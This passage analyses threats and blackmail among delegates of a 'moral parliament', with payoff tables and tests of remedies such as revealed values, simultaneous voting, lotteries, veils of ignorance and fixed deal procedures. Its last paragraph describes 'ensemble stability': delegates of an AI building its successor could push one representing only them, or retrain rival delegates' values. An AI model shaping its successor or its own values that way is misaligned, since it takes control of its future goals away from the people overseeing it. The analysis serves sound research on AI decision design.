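Suppose the parliament is voting only on P and on a new setting, S, which passes users' questions about food to animal-welfare researchers. (S no longer refers to the advertising setting.) S is worth 0 to A, +1 to B and −6 to C. B votes for it and C against it, so A's vote decides. Without bargaining, A would vote no. Instead, A threatens to vote for S unless C votes for P.

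| What happens | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat: both settings fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C gives in: P passes, S fails | +5 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| C refuses: P fails, S passes | 0 | +1 | −6 | −5 |

C gives in, because losing 2 is better than losing 6. A gains 5 and gives up nothing it values. The threat is easy to believe, since A would lose nothing by carrying it out. The problem doesn't show up in the utilitarian sum, which rises from 0 to 2.

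If A had intended to vote for S all along, the same deal would be an ordinary trade, and C would be 4 better off. So whether the deal is blackmail or trade depends on what A would have done without it. Ord calls confidence that the other side is making a real concession "counterfactual trust", and considers the need for it a big obstacle to moral trade. Contracts can't secure it, and people may not know what they would have done otherwise.

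Paying people to refrain from something also gives them a reason to start doing it. Ord gives the example of a person who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if offers did more harm than good. His reply works for Victoria, who can keep her money, but C isn't the one making offers, and a single refusal leaves it 6 worse off. Refusal works better as a known policy. If A were sure that C would never give in, A would gain nothing from proposing S or voting for it, though A could respond with its own policy of always carrying out its threats.

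C's position also depends on having no other trading partner. If Q and R were on the agenda, C could offer to vote for Q if B supported R and opposed S. B would then get 4, C 3, and A −2. Threats are most dangerous when the agenda is short or the victim has no other partner.

### Testing the remedies

Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail but could not fully define it. The example suggests one possible rule, that no delegate may demand something in return for a vote it would have cast anyway. A would have voted against S, so its demand breaks this rule. But A could get around the rule just by claiming that it mildly likes S.

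A suggestion from the LessWrong thread would close that gap. Since the parliament is imaginary, its designer can make all delegates display their true values, so everyone would see A's 0. Without the rule, this openness would help A, who would also see C's −6 and know how much it could demand. And if A truly valued S at 0.1, the rule would let A trade its vote for C's vote on P, with the same result of 5, −1 and −2. The rule leaves C open to very hard bargains, but it removes A's reason to propose measures it doesn't care about.

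Another participant wanted the parliament to hold all its votes at once, mainly to stop delegates from bargaining over the order. In the example, this defeats the threat because A can't wait to see how C votes on P before voting on S. But this works only if delegates can't bind themselves. Software that enforces conditional deals would also enforce "S passes unless C votes for P", and without enforcement the ordinary trades would fail too.

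Bostrom's imagined lottery doesn't help either. If each option's chance equals its share of the vote, A's switch raises the chance of S from one-third to two-thirds. C loses 2 in expectation from that switch but only 2/3 from voting for P, so C still gives in, though it loses a third as much as before. C also loses 2 in expectation if S is just put on the agenda, because B's vote gives S a one-third chance. The thread records a related worry of Yudkowsky's, that a delegate could threaten to vote against something important. One participant noted that a lone objector is harmless under a majority threshold but not under a lottery. If 101 delegates vote on a measure worth 1,000 to each of 100 of them, a single "no" lowers the expected value for each of the others by about 10, and they would make concessions to avoid it.

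Perhaps delegates should negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which decisions will come up. C would agree to a ban on threats at that stage. A might not, since an outlook that is indifferent to many issues can make many threats at no loss to itself. A thicker veil would also hide which outlook each delegate represents. But a delegate with an equal chance of being A, B or C would expect to gain 2/3 from the threat and might vote to allow it. If C lost 5 from P instead of 2, C would still give in, the expected gain would fall to −1/3, and the delegates would prefer a ban.

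The most effective remedy in the thread replaces clever delegates with a fixed procedure for accepting deals, which also makes it the least like a parliament. Suppose each delegate votes its own view unless it has a deal, votes no when it has no view, and accepts a deal only if it prefers the result to the outcome without trading. C compares −2 with 0 and refuses, so A votes against S and nobody loses anything. Such delegates would miss any compromise that the procedure didn't anticipate, and they could still sell votes on measures that would pass anyway.

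A single bargain for the whole parliament needs the same protection. When P, Q, R and S are all on the list and the fallback is the result without trading, the Nash solution gives C about 1.3. If the fallback instead includes A's announced vote for S, C gets about 0.3 and A and B get about 3.1 each, even though S never passes.

Some proposals threaten a delegation's place in the parliament. The thread describes this problem, which participants in two workshops named ensemble stability. When an AI that follows a parliament is about to build its successor, some delegates may propose one that represents only them. A and B could pass such a proposal by two votes to one, and C would concede almost anything to stop it. The participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. A special rule for successors would need a definition without loopholes, which they considered hard to write.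 Keeping seat allocation off the agenda would stop the crudest version, but A and B could still vote to retrain C's delegates to care less about R.
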